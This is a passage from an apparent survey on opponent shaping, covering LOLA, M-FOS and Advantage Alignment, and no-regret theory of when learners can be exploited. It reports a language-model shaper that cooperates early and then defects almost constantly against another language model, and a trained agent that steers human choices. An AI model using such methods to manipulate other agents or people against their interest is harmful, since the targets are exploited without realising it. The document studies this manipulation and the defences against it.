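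Disclosure would change the result in the ultimatum game. If someone warned the receiver that senders sometimes pose as random, and it could add this possibility to its list, it would need only a few low offers to detect the pretence. The sender therefore relies on the receiver's ignorance, like the propagandist and unlike the prosecutor. That is a good reason to call the sender's behaviour manipulation in the critical sense, at least when the players haven't agreed to a game in which bluffing is normal.

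The receiver's designer may be partly responsible for the deception, having chosen the list of hypotheses and been able to make it longer, but this doesn't excuse the sender, just as a liar isn't excused because the victim could have checked. The sender has even less excuse when the target is a person. The 2023 study cites an estimate that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average, and it compares its game to online pricing and recommendation systems. Shoppers can't add levels to their own reasoning the way a designer can extend a list of hypotheses, and a warning may not help them much if the system can anticipate their response.

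## Steering another agent's learning steps

The sender in the ultimatum game misleads a receiver for one game, but a target that is still learning carries its changed policy into later games, including those against other players. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of influence in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where closely related training methods have produced both steady cooperation and nearly total exploitation.

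### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. The table gives the shaper's reward first and the target's second.

| | Target cooperates | Target defects |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Shaper defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so two players who meet only once both defect and get −2 each. Over many rounds, a player can base its choices on the other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player who defects against it once and then cooperates again gains 1 in the first of those rounds but loses 2 in the next, so a player who cares enough about future rounds does better to keep cooperating.

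Naive learners rarely discover this. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave each player a policy of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Two naive learners ended up averaging −1.98 per round, which means they defected almost constantly. Early in training, neither player reliably rewards the other for cooperating, so defection earns more and each learning step makes it more likely.

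### Differentiating through the target's next step

LOLA, the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, changes what the shaper tries to maximise. Let θ be the shaper's parameters and φ the target's, and let V_S and V_T be their expected total rewards. If the target is a naive learner with step size α, its next learning step is

Δφ = α ∂V_T/∂φ.

A naive shaper would try to increase V_S(θ, φ), treating φ as fixed. LOLA tries to increase V_S(θ, φ + Δφ), which is its reward after the target has taken that step. For a small step,

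V_S(θ, φ + Δφ) ≈ V_S(θ, φ) + (Δφ)ᵀ ∂V_S/∂φ.

The target's step depends on θ, because the shaper's behaviour determines which changes would benefit the target. Differentiating with respect to θ, with a step size of δ for the shaper, gives

shaper's step = δ ∂V_S/∂θ + δα (∂²V_T/∂θ∂φ) ∂V_S/∂φ.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, ∂V_S/∂φ shows which changes in the target would benefit the shaper, and the mixed derivative measures how changing the shaper's policy would redirect the target's learning step. Sane and colleagues' belief-shaping calculation has the same structure. Foerster and colleagues omit a further term for how θ affects the value to the shaper of a given step by the target.

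For the policy-gradient learner at the gate, the two terms have opposite signs. Suppose the learner opens the gate with probability *p* = 0.5 and has a step size of 0.1. When the gate is open, the shaper earns 1 for helping and 2 for betraying, so a shaper that helps in a fraction *h* of encounters expects *p*(2 − *h*). For a naive shaper, the slope with respect to *h* is −*p*, or −0.5, so it helps less and less until the learner keeps the gate shut and both earn nothing.

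LOLA also accounts for the target's expected reward being *p*(4*h* − 3), so a small increase in *h* raises the slope the target follows by four times as much. If *h* is 0.5, each unit of *p* is worth 1.5 to the shaper, so the second term is 0.1 × 4 × 1.5 = 0.6. This outweighs the −0.5, so the shaper helps more.

The two terms balance when *h* is 0.75 and *p* is 0.5, so the target stops changing. The shaper then earns 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625, while the target earns 0, the same as if it never opened the gate. The shaper gives just enough help to keep the target from closing the gate, much as the prosecutor gives the judge just enough evidence to convict.

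In the prisoner's dilemma, being shaped benefited the target. When Foerster and colleagues paired LOLA with a naive learner, LOLA averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each, so the target gained 0.45 from being shaped and the shaper gained 0.71. Two LOLA agents did better still, averaging −1.04 each, and mostly learned tit-for-tat. LOLA cooperates because cooperating conditionally gives the other player a reason to learn to cooperate, even though LOLA's objective does not reward it for the other player's success.

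The basic version of LOLA needs its target's actual parameters, reward function and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from the target's observed moves. In the test game, two players collect coins, and each player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to the parameters, and about 60% when they used estimates.

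### Reciprocity without second derivatives

The mixed derivative in LOLA is hard to estimate from sampled games, and the estimates are noisy. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) avoid it in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. They assume that the target tries to maximise its own reward and is more likely to choose actions it expects to bring high reward. A shaper can then influence the target by changing how much reward each of the target's actions brings.

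The method uses advantages, which measure how much better a pair of actions turned out for a player than that player would have expected in that situation. If A_S and A_T are the shaper's and the target's advantages, the shaper trains on

A\*(*t*) = A_S(*t*) + βγ [Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A_S(*k*)] A_T(*t*),

where γ discounts rewards that are further apart in time and β sets the strength of the shaping. An ordinary policy gradient would use only A_S(*t*). The sum in brackets is positive if the game has gone better than expected for the shaper so far.

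Suppose the target did something at step *k* that benefited the shaper. The target will do it again if good things follow, so the shaper should favour actions that benefit the target later on. If the target's action hurt the shaper, the shaper should instead favour actions that later hurt the target, to discourage it from repeating the action.

For example, suppose β and γ are about 1, and an action loses the shaper 0.5 and gains the target 1. If the sum in brackets is 2, A\* is −0.5 + 2 × 1 = 1.5, so training makes the action more likely. If the sum is −2, A\* is −2.5, and training makes it less likely. Training therefore favours reciprocity, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the trained agents' behaviour closely resembled tit-for-tat.

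Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's extra term can be written as a product of the two players' advantages, given a simplifying condition on how the target's policy is parametrised. In the coin game, their agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a player that always cooperates, and a player that always defects couldn't exploit them. The shaper still needs to estimate the target's advantages, which depend on the target's rewards. In a negotiation game where players normally know only their own valuations, they made the valuations public because their method would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

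A later application suggests that some of this cooperation comes from errors in the estimates. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to a simulation where companies decide how much to spend on reducing climate risk and investors decide which companies to fund. Its agents produced more total wealth than ordinary learners, including learners that investors rewarded for caring about the climate. If an agent's estimates were accurate, its past advantages would average zero, but early in training the estimates lag behind an improving policy. Outcomes are then repeatedly better than expected, so the sum in brackets tends to be positive and the shaping term favours whatever benefits the other agents, almost as if everyone were maximising the total. This bias fades as the estimates catch up, but by then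 it may already have steered the agents away from mutual defection. All the agents in these runs used Advantage Alignment, so the results don't show how a naive target would fare.

### Learning to shape by trial and error

LOLA looks one learning step ahead and assumes that the target is naive. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both limits by treating the whole learning process as a game. In its method, M-FOS, each move is the choice of a policy for an entire episode of the prisoner's dilemma. The target then updates its own policy, and the shaper chooses again. The shaper learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over 100 such episodes, without differentiating the target's learning rule or even knowing what the rule is.

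The table gives average rewards per round from Lu and colleagues' experiments. They trained M-FOS either with PPO or with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best-scoring versions of an agent and makes random changes to them.

| Shaper | Target | Shaper's reward | Target's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive learner) | Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
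| M-FOS (genetic algorithm) | Naive learner | −0.75 | −1.69 |
| M-FOS (PPO) | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS (genetic algorithm) | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS (PPO) | LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS had the same objective in every matchup, but its targets fared very differently. The naive learner did better than usual against the version trained with a genetic algorithm and worse against the one trained with PPO. The pattern reversed for LOLA, which the genetic version exploited and the PPO version cooperated with. A designer who knew only the shaper's reward function couldn't have predicted which targets would suffer.

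The target's average of −2.14 is worse than it could have got by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS pushed the naive learner below −2 by exploiting the time the learner took to adapt. It played tit-for-tat until the target was cooperating, then alternated between always defecting and a policy that gave the target some reason to cooperate. Each time, the target took a small step towards the best reply to the policy it had just faced, but M-FOS then switched policies.

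Lu and colleagues also tried a target without this weakness. It could see M-FOS's next policy in advance and played the best reply to it. M-FOS still averaged a reward of −0.71, well above the −1 of mutual cooperation, by using a strategy close to extortion. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can extort its opponent by fixing the relationship between their rewards, so that the opponent can raise its own reward only by raising the extortioner's even more.

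Under one extortion policy for the rewards used above, the shaper cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 if it defected while the target cooperated, 0.3 if it cooperated while the target defected, and never after mutual defection. If the target always cooperates, the shaper ends up cooperating in 5/7 of rounds. The shaper then averages −0.71 per round and the target −1.57. Compared with mutual defection, the shaper gains 1.29 and the target 0.43. If the target always defects, both soon get −2 in every round. Cooperating is therefore the target's best reply, even though the shaper gains three times as much.

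The extorted target is under pressure, like the patient who takes a pill to keep the doctor happy, and is not mistaken about the shaper's policy. It could resist only by holding out for a better offer. Lu and colleagues note that a target might do this if it knows its opponent can change policies, by punishing extortion until the opponent gives it up. The naive learner, by contrast, loses because it assumes the shaper's policy will stay the same.

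Shaping can also hurt both sides. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but if they crash, each gets a payoff of −100. LOLA learned to go straight so that its opponent would learn to swerve. This gave it a payoff of 0.94 against a naive learner, which got −0.97. When two LOLA agents played each other, both went straight, and they averaged −85.96 each.

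### Language models as shapers and targets

Earlier experiments used policies consisting of a few probabilities or a small neural network. Garcia Segura and colleagues used two copies of Gemma 2, a language model with about two billion parameters, and trained both with PPO. Each model's prompt described the rewards and asked for a one-letter answer. The target's prompt also gave the previous round's moves. The shaper's prompt added a count of how often each outcome had occurred since the start of the five-episode trial, which gave the shaper indirect evidence of how the target was changing.

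In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 3 each, mutual defection earns 1 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while the cooperator earns 0. They also used matching pennies and the stag hunt. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer.

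| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The prisoner's dilemma result is more extreme than anything M-FOS achieved or extortion could achieve. The target cooperated almost every time with a shaper that almost always defected, although the target could have guaranteed itself a payoff of at least 1 by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the target cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing.

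Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with targets that started out more or less cooperative. They varied this by changing the letters that stood for the two moves, because the untrained model preferred some letters to others. When the target initially cooperated about 75% of the time, the shaper quickly stopped cooperating. When the target initially cooperated only about 25% of the time, the shaper cooperated for longer before exploiting it. The initially uncooperative targets still finished with an average of only 0.07, compared with 0.01 for the initially cooperative ones, while the shaper finished with almost 4 in both cases. Someone who saw only the early episodes might have thought the shaper was trying to teach the target to cooperate.

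To rule out extra information as the only reason the shaper won, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a running count of the current episode's outcomes. Both players still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Changing the prompt's layout weakened the exploitation but didn't prevent it, and the shaper still earned 3.50 to the target's 0.53.

In the last two rows of the table, the target gained from being shaped. The stag hunt already gives both players a reason to coordinate, and the shaper kept them from settling on the safer but worse outcome. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the experimenters raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, while the target still had the usual incentive to defect. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to the shaper cooperating and the target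 defecting, where the shaper's own payoff is the lower of the two.

All of these results come from one small model that could output only one letter at a time. Larger models that can communicate with each other might be better at shaping other agents' learning, but they might also be better at detecting it.

### Shaping people

The same approach works on people, who also learn from rewards. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan first trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in a task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a shaper against this network, and tested the shaper on new participants. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the shaper controlled when each option would give a reward. It had to make the same number of rewards available on both options, but its timing of them led people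 to choose the target option about 70% of the time.

Another task was a trust game. In each round, the participant invested some money, the investment tripled in value, and the shaper decided how much to give back. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train one shaper to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two sides' earnings more equal. Both succeeded. Neither shaper had to say anything false, because the participants learned only from real payments.

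### Paying the target

The shapers described so far change the target's reward by changing how they themselves play. Yang and colleagues' agents can also give the target reward directly. Earlier experiments showed that such an agent can defect while the ordinary learner it rewards cooperates. Whether this harms the target depends on whether the rewards it receives from the agent count toward its total reward.

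Yang and colleagues' paper shows mathematically that the target's learning steps move towards cooperation only if the shaper pays it at least 1 more for cooperating than for defecting, because defecting always earns the target 1 more from the game itself. If the shaper pays 1.5 each time the target cooperates and then defects, the target gets −3 from the game and 1.5 from the shaper. Its total of −1.5 is better than the −2 it would get from mutual defection. If the shaper had to give up 1.5 of its own reward, it would also end up with −1.5, and the trade would be fair.

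In this experiment, though, the shaper could create up to 3 points for the target at will and still keep its full reward of 0. If those points are worth something to the target, it has been well compensated. If they are only numbers that its learning rule adds to its reward, the shaper has led it into the worst outcome in the game by giving it something worthless. The experiment can't show which description is right, because the target has no interests apart from the reward it learns from.

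Payments can also support a useful division of labour. In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river, which leaves it less time to pick them. Of two agents trained by Yang and colleagues, one came to clean the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected far more than ordinary learners, which competed for the apples.

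### Led unawares against one's own interest

In *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) reviews methods that let agents alter one another's rewards, and warns that they increase the risk of manipulation. He says manipulation occurs when an agent doesn't realise that another agent is deceiving it into adopting "policies which are not actually in its own best interest". The deceiver may hide its intentions or convince the target that a poor strategy is a good one. In one example game, apples grow back only if players leave enough on the trees. An agent with unlimited power to give rewards could reward the others for staying away from the apples and keep most of them for itself.

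This account fits shaping better than definitions that cover only individual statements, because it concerns the policy the target ends up with. But it needs a standard for the target's interest. In the apple example, the other agents may be maximising their total reward when they stay away, since the payments are part of it. They are acting against their own interest only if that interest is measured in apples. Anyone applying the account to paid learners therefore has to specify what the learners wanted before they were paid.

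Where there are no payments, it is hard to choose a baseline for judging whether shaping is good for the target. LOLA's naive target averages −1.54, which is better than it would get with another naive learner but worse than it would get from mutual cooperation, so one can describe the same policy as serving the target's interest or as falling short of it. The cases are clearest when the target gets less than it could have guaranteed itself without any knowledge of the shaper, because no plausible baseline makes that result good for the target. M-FOS's target falls below −2, and Garcia Segura and colleagues' target earns 0.10 when it could have had at least 1.

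The requirement that the target be unaware of the deception separates the naive learner from the extorted one. A target that sees the extortioner's policy and plays the best reply to it knows what is happening, and cooperating is in its interest under the circumstances. On Chelărescu's account, it hasn't been manipulated, although it might have been on an account that counts pressure as manipulation. The requirement is less helpful for comparing shapers that face the same naive learner. The target is as unaware of a shaper leading it to the stag as of one leading it to give up nearly all its reward, so only the outcome can distinguish the two cases.

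Chelărescu suggests letting agents reject rewards from others with a bad reputation, which could protect a target from harmful rewards. This offers less protection against LOLA or M-FOS, which influence the target through the ordinary results of playing the game. To reject that influence, the target would have to stop learning from some of its own experience, or use a learning rule that limits how much other agents can gain by steering it.

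### Is opponent shaping direct manipulation?

Alon and colleagues call opponent shaping direct manipulation. The label can seem apt for LOLA because its equation contains the target's learning step and a term for changing that step.

However, LOLA changes only its own policy, θ, and the target still computes its own learning steps. When the target learns from sampled games, the shaper influences it only through moves and their results, which is also how the spy influences its observers. Yang and colleagues likewise say that LOLA exerts its influence through actions, and they reserve "direct" for their own agents, whose rewards to the target enter its learning step without passing through the game.

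This reply needs a qualification, because in many of the prisoner's dilemma experiments, including all of those in the M-FOS table, the players never sample any moves. The program calculates each player's expected reward exactly from both policies, and the target follows the exact slope of its own expected reward. Its learning step therefore uses the shaper's true policy instead of observed moves. This makes the influence less like tampering, since the target has better information about the shaper than any real player would have.

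In these experiments, the shaper has unusually direct access to the target. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents can neither alter nor read each other's models. LOLA with exact parameters satisfies the first assumption but violates the second, as does M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma, where it sees the target's current policy. But a shaper doesn't need to read the target's model to exploit it. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper satisfies both assumptions, because it sees only past moves, and it exploits its target more thoroughly than either LOLA or M-FOS.

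Alon and colleagues are right that changing an agent's long-term behavior differs from misleading it about a single game. If Garcia Segura and colleagues' target went on to play a stranger, it would presumably begin by cooperating, and the stranger could take advantage of a habit the shaper had created. But the difference is in how long the effect lasts, and a shaper can produce a lasting effect using only ordinary moves. The effect depends on the target's learning rule working as designed, whereas calling it "direct" suggests that the shaper has bypassed that rule.

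### What a shaped learner believes

If shaping works by deceiving the target, the target must have a false belief. The naive learner in the M-FOS experiments has no stored beliefs, but its learning step is correct for the shaper's current policy. If one treats this as a belief about the present, the belief is true. The learner is wrong about the future, because the step is useful only if the shaper keeps playing the same way, and M-FOS doesn't. The fictitious-play learner makes the same mistake.

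Comparing the two M-FOS results gives a rough idea of how much M-FOS gains from this mistake. It averaged −0.71 against the target that could see its next policy and −0.51 against the naive learner, so most of its gain over mutual cooperation didn't depend on the target being wrong about what M-FOS would do next.

It is harder to say what false belief, if any, the language-model target holds. Defecting raises its payoff by 1 whether or not the shaper cooperates, so expecting the shaper to cooperate wouldn't explain why the target cooperates. Cooperating makes sense only if it affects what the shaper does later. The shaper's cooperation in the next round would add 3 to the target's payoff, so, looking one round ahead, the target acts as if cooperating now raises the probability of that cooperation by more than 1/3. By the end of training, the shaper was cooperating in at most about 3% of rounds,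 so if the target does believe this, it is badly wrong.

The target's cooperation may not reflect a belief at all. Under the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, an agent believes something only if it would act differently after observing that the belief was false. The target saw in its prompt after every round that the shaper had defected, yet it kept cooperating. More likely, it had almost stopped defecting and so had almost no experience of what defecting would earn. A policy-gradient learner improves by comparing the results of actions it has tried, so it can keep choosing a worse action for a long time if it never tries the alternative. The level-2 receiver that accepted every low offer from a threshold sender was stuck in a similar way.

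If this explanation is right, the shaper exploited its target almost completely without deceiving it in Sahbane and colleagues' sense. It still acted on purpose, at least by Ward and colleagues' test. If the target were certain to cooperate whatever happened, the shaper would have no reason to cooperate early in training, or to do so for longer with targets that began by defecting.

It also means that disclosure wouldn't help this target the way it would help the receiver in the ultimatum game. That receiver could add a new kind of sender to its list of possible senders. This target has only a habit, with no such list to update, and it had already seen the shaper defect in nearly every round. It would have to try defecting often enough to learn that defecting earned it more reward.

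## Learning algorithms that can and cannot be exploited

The right learning rule can limit what a shaper gains by steering a target. Game theorists have worked out which rules do this, defining manipulability as a property of the learner. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can earn steadily more than it could by committing to one fixed strategy.

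### The Stackelberg value and two kinds of regret

The benchmark in this definition is the Stackelberg value. Suppose the shaper announces a strategy, which may be a random mix of actions, and keeps to it. The target then plays its best reply, and ties go the shaper's way. The Stackelberg value *V* is the most the shaper can earn per round like this:

*V* = max *u*(α, *b*), over every mix α and every action *b* that is a best reply to α,

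where *u* is the shaper's payoff.

A real target has to learn what the shaper is doing. Let *r*ₜ(*b*) be what action *b* would have earned the target in round *t*, given the shaper's move in that round, and let *b*ₜ be the action the target chose. Then

regret = max over *b* of Σₜ [*r*ₜ(*b*) − *r*ₜ(*b*ₜ)]

swap regret = max over *f* of Σₜ [*r*ₜ(*f*(*b*ₜ)) − *r*ₜ(*b*ₜ)],

where *f* names a replacement for each action. For a commuter who drives on some days and cycles on others, regret is what the commuter would have gained by travelling the same way every day. Swap regret also counts what the commuter would have gained by taking the train only on the cycling days. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero however the opponent plays, and a "no-swap-regret" algorithm meets the same standard for swap regret, which is harder.

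Fictitious play isn't a no-regret algorithm, because an opponent who can predict its choices can make every one of them earn nothing. Common no-regret algorithms therefore randomise, but give most of the probability to the actions that would have earned the highest total payoff so far. For example, exponential weights multiplies an action's weight by a fixed factor for each unit of payoff it would have earned. An algorithm is called mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total is far behind the best.

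### Leading a no-regret learner astray

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) showed that a shaper can exploit every mean-based learner in the following game. The shaper's payoff comes first, and the 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Target plays Left | Target plays Middle | Target plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
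| Shaper plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper would like to play Bottom while the target plays Right, but no fixed strategy gives it an average payoff above 0. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the target's best reply is Middle and the shaper gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average when the target plays Right, and no more when the target plays another column. *V* is therefore 0.

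Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the shaper plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the target starts with Left and then always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, which is roughly what a mean-based learner does.

| Rounds | Shaper | Target | Totals at the end for Left, Middle, Right | Shaper earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
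| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

When the shaper switches to Bottom, Left begins to lose 1 per round, but its lead lasts 50 rounds. Middle is now the best action by far, but its total is still −450 because of what it would have lost in the first half, so the target moves to Right and stays there. The shaper averages 0.9 per round instead of 0.

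The target finishes with a total of 0, and no single action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned that much more by playing Middle every time it played Right. Like the ally-game target that relies on an outdated estimate, it has accurate records but applies them to a shaper that has since changed its behaviour.

The shaper has to know when to stop playing Bottom. If it continued after round 1,000, Middle would take the lead and the shaper would lose 2 per round, erasing its whole gain in another 450 rounds.

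### Why low swap regret protects the target

Deng and colleagues prove that the shaper's average payoff against a no-swap-regret learner can't stay above *V*. Let α be the shaper's mix of actions in the rounds where the target played Right. If another action were clearly better against α, the target would have gained by swapping Right for it, and its swap regret would be high. So Right must be close to a best reply to α, unless the target hardly ever plays it. Since *V* is the most the shaper can earn when the target plays a best reply, the shaper can't have averaged much more than *V* in those rounds. The same holds for Left and Middle, and therefore for the whole game.

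Low regret alone doesn't support this argument, because regret compares the target's actions with the shaper's behaviour over the whole game. In the example, the shaper played Top and Bottom equally often overall, and Right is a best reply to that mix. But in the rounds when the target played Right, the shaper played only Bottom.

The standard way to build a no-swap-regret algorithm, which Hartline credits to Blum and Mansour, is to run one no-regret learner for each action. Every round, each learner recommends probabilities for all the actions. The algorithm then solves α*A* = α for the probabilities α, where the rows of *A* are the recommendations. If it picks a learner according to α and follows that learner's recommendation, it also plays each action with the probabilities α. The learner assigned to Right is therefore picked with the same probability that Right is played, and it has no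 record from earlier rounds when the target first turns to Right. In the example, Middle would look better than Right almost at once.

Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to prevent exploitation in constant-sum games and when the target has only two actions. With two actions, the only possible swaps are playing the first throughout, playing the second throughout, or exchanging them, and the regret for exchanging them is the sum of the regrets for the other two swaps.

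The prisoner's dilemma has two actions, so this result bears on the language-model target that Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper exploited. The target cooperated in nearly every round, and defecting would have earned it 1 more each time, so its regret was close to 1 per round. A no-regret learner would have stopped cooperating. But a no-regret learner would also defect against tit-for-tat, because regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed and so leaves out the cooperation that a cooperative move would have brought in the next round. One way to avoid this is to count a policy for a whole episode as a single action, but then the target has far more than two actions and needs low swap regret again.

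Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If an algorithm has swap regret *R* against some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a shaper can earn *R*/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the same number of rounds. In their game, the shaper's payoff in each round is half of what the target would have gained by making the best swap. In the example above, the shaper would earn 225 in total, half of what the target would have gained by playing Middle instead of Right. Against a target that plays a best reply, the shaper can't earn more than 0, because no swap improves on a best reply.

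Low swap regret is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a learner to be safe in every game of this kind. A learner with high swap regret may still be safe in the games it plays, because the proof uses a game designed specifically for that learner.

### Slow protection and private information

These guarantees concern the long run, and Hartline gives an example of how long that can be. The shaper earns 1 if it plays Up and the target plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The target earns a small amount ε if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. Its best reply to any use of Up is Right, so *V* is 0. But the target loses only ε each time it plays Left against Up. With ε = 0.01, a target whose average swap regret has fallen to 0.005 may still be playing Left half the time, which gives the shaper 0.5 per round.

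For payoffs between 0 and 1, a good algorithm with *k* actions guarantees an average swap regret of at most 2√(*k* ln *k* / *n*) after *n* rounds. With two actions, this bound falls below 0.005 only after about 220,000 rounds, and limiting this shaper's gain to 0.05 per round could take 22 million. These are worst-case figures, and in the meantime the target loses very little, never more than a hundredth of what the shaper gains.

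Private information is a more serious problem. A bidder in a repeated auction, for example, might value the item differently each time without the seller knowing the value. Mansour and colleagues found simple games in which a shaper can beat its Stackelberg value by a steady margin, even if the bidder takes the seemingly natural approach of running a separate no-swap-regret learner for each possible value. The earlier proof fails because the rounds that justify the bidder's action at one value may differ from those that justify its action at another. The bidder's whole plan may then not be a good reply to any single mix of the shaper's actions.

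Their solution, polytope swap regret, compares whole plans, each of which sets an action for every possible value. Low polytope swap regret is enough to hold the shaper to *V*, though they left open whether it is necessary. The running time of their algorithm grows with the number of plans, and with 10 actions and 5 possible values there are 100,000 plans. Hartline notes that games with several moves in sequence also need stronger conditions than low swap regret. Poker and Avalon have both private information and sequences of moves, so the basic theorem doesn't cover them.

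### When the target gains from being manipulable

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who pays a worker a share of the results. In its main example, success is worth 1 to the employer. Full effort always succeeds and costs the worker 1/2, half effort succeeds half the time and costs 1/6, and no effort never succeeds. The best fixed contracts pay the worker 1/3 or 2/3 of each success, and both leave the employer with 1/3 per round on average, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

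Against a mean-based worker, the employer can do better by paying just over 2/3 for 600 rounds and nothing after that. The worker makes full effort while paid and earns about 100. Half effort would also have earned about 100 by then, and without pay this amount falls by only 1/6 per round. So the worker switches to half effort for the 600 unpaid rounds and ends up with about 0, while the employer earns 500. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a "free-fall" contract and prove that an employer who pays a share of the results can't do better than the best free-fall contract against a mean-based worker.

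Whether the worker has lost anything depends on which fixed share is the baseline. The worker would have earned 200 with a share of 2/3 and nothing with a share of 1/3, but the employer is indifferent between the two.

In other cases, both sides do better. Here is one with invented numbers:

| Effort | Cost to worker | Value to employer | Share needed to get this effort | Employer's profit at that share |
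|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Medium | 2.6 | 14 | 40% | 8.4 |
| High | 23.4 | 40 | 80% | 8 |

The best fixed contract pays 10%, so the employer makes 9 per round and the worker makes nothing. If the employer instead pays 80% for 100 rounds and then nothing for 100 rounds, the worker first works at high effort and earns 860, then works at medium effort without pay and loses 260. Overall, the worker makes 600, or 3 per round, and the employer makes 2,200, or 11 per round. A no-swap-regret worker would have stopped working soon after the pay stopped. The employer would then have had no reason to pay so well earlier, and the worker would have made nothing.

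Guruganesh and colleagues prove that cases like this are not rare and that the improvement for both sides can be arbitrarily large. In auctions, by contrast, a seller can leave a mean-based buyer with nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues also find that the employer's advantage over the best fixed contract shrinks sharply if the employer is even mildly uncertain how long the job will last.

The definition counts what the shaper gains, and the target may gain too, so "manipulable" does not imply "likely to be harmed". This also applies to LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. If the game is a single round, *V* is −2, so LOLA's average of −1.28 against a naive learner counts as manipulation, although the naive learner gained as well.

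Being impossible to manipulate also does not always make a learner better off. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares algorithms by what they earn against every possible opponent, assuming that the opponent knows the algorithm and exploits it as fully as possible. In some games, popular no-regret algorithms such as multiplicative weights are poor choices because another algorithm does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. No-swap-regret algorithms never have this defect, but infinitely many other algorithms also avoid it, including some that allow swap regret.

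A learner with some idea of what its opponent wants can use this freedom. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) shows how to compute the best no-regret algorithm for a known range of possible opponents. In effect, the algorithm offers each kind of opponent a pattern of play that suits both players, and switches to no-swap-regret learning if the opponent deviates.

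### Persuading a receiver that learns

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a signalling rule that the receiver knows. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) instead let the sender change its rule in every round, and the receiver, who does not know the rule, learns from experience how to respond to each signal.

They show that such a sender can exploit a mean-based receiver by reversing its code. In their example, two states, A and B, are equally likely, and the receiver has the same payoffs as the target in Deng and colleagues' game, with A in place of Top and B in place of Bottom. The sender gains 2 if the receiver plays Right in state B, loses 2 if it plays Right in state A, and gets 0 otherwise. No signalling rule the sender could commit to would earn it more than 0.

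Suppose there are 2,000 rounds. For the first 1,000, the sender sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B, and then swaps them. The receiver sees signal 1 with state A about 500 times and then with state B about 500 times, which repeats the earlier example. It plays Left for the first 50 of those state B rounds and Right for the other 450, so the sender earns 900. After signal 2, the receiver learns to play Middle and keeps doing so, which doesn't reduce the sender's total.

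This sender hides less information than the prosecutor did, since the signal identifies the state perfectly in each half of the game. The receiver makes mistakes in the second half because it still interprets the signals by the meanings they had in the first.

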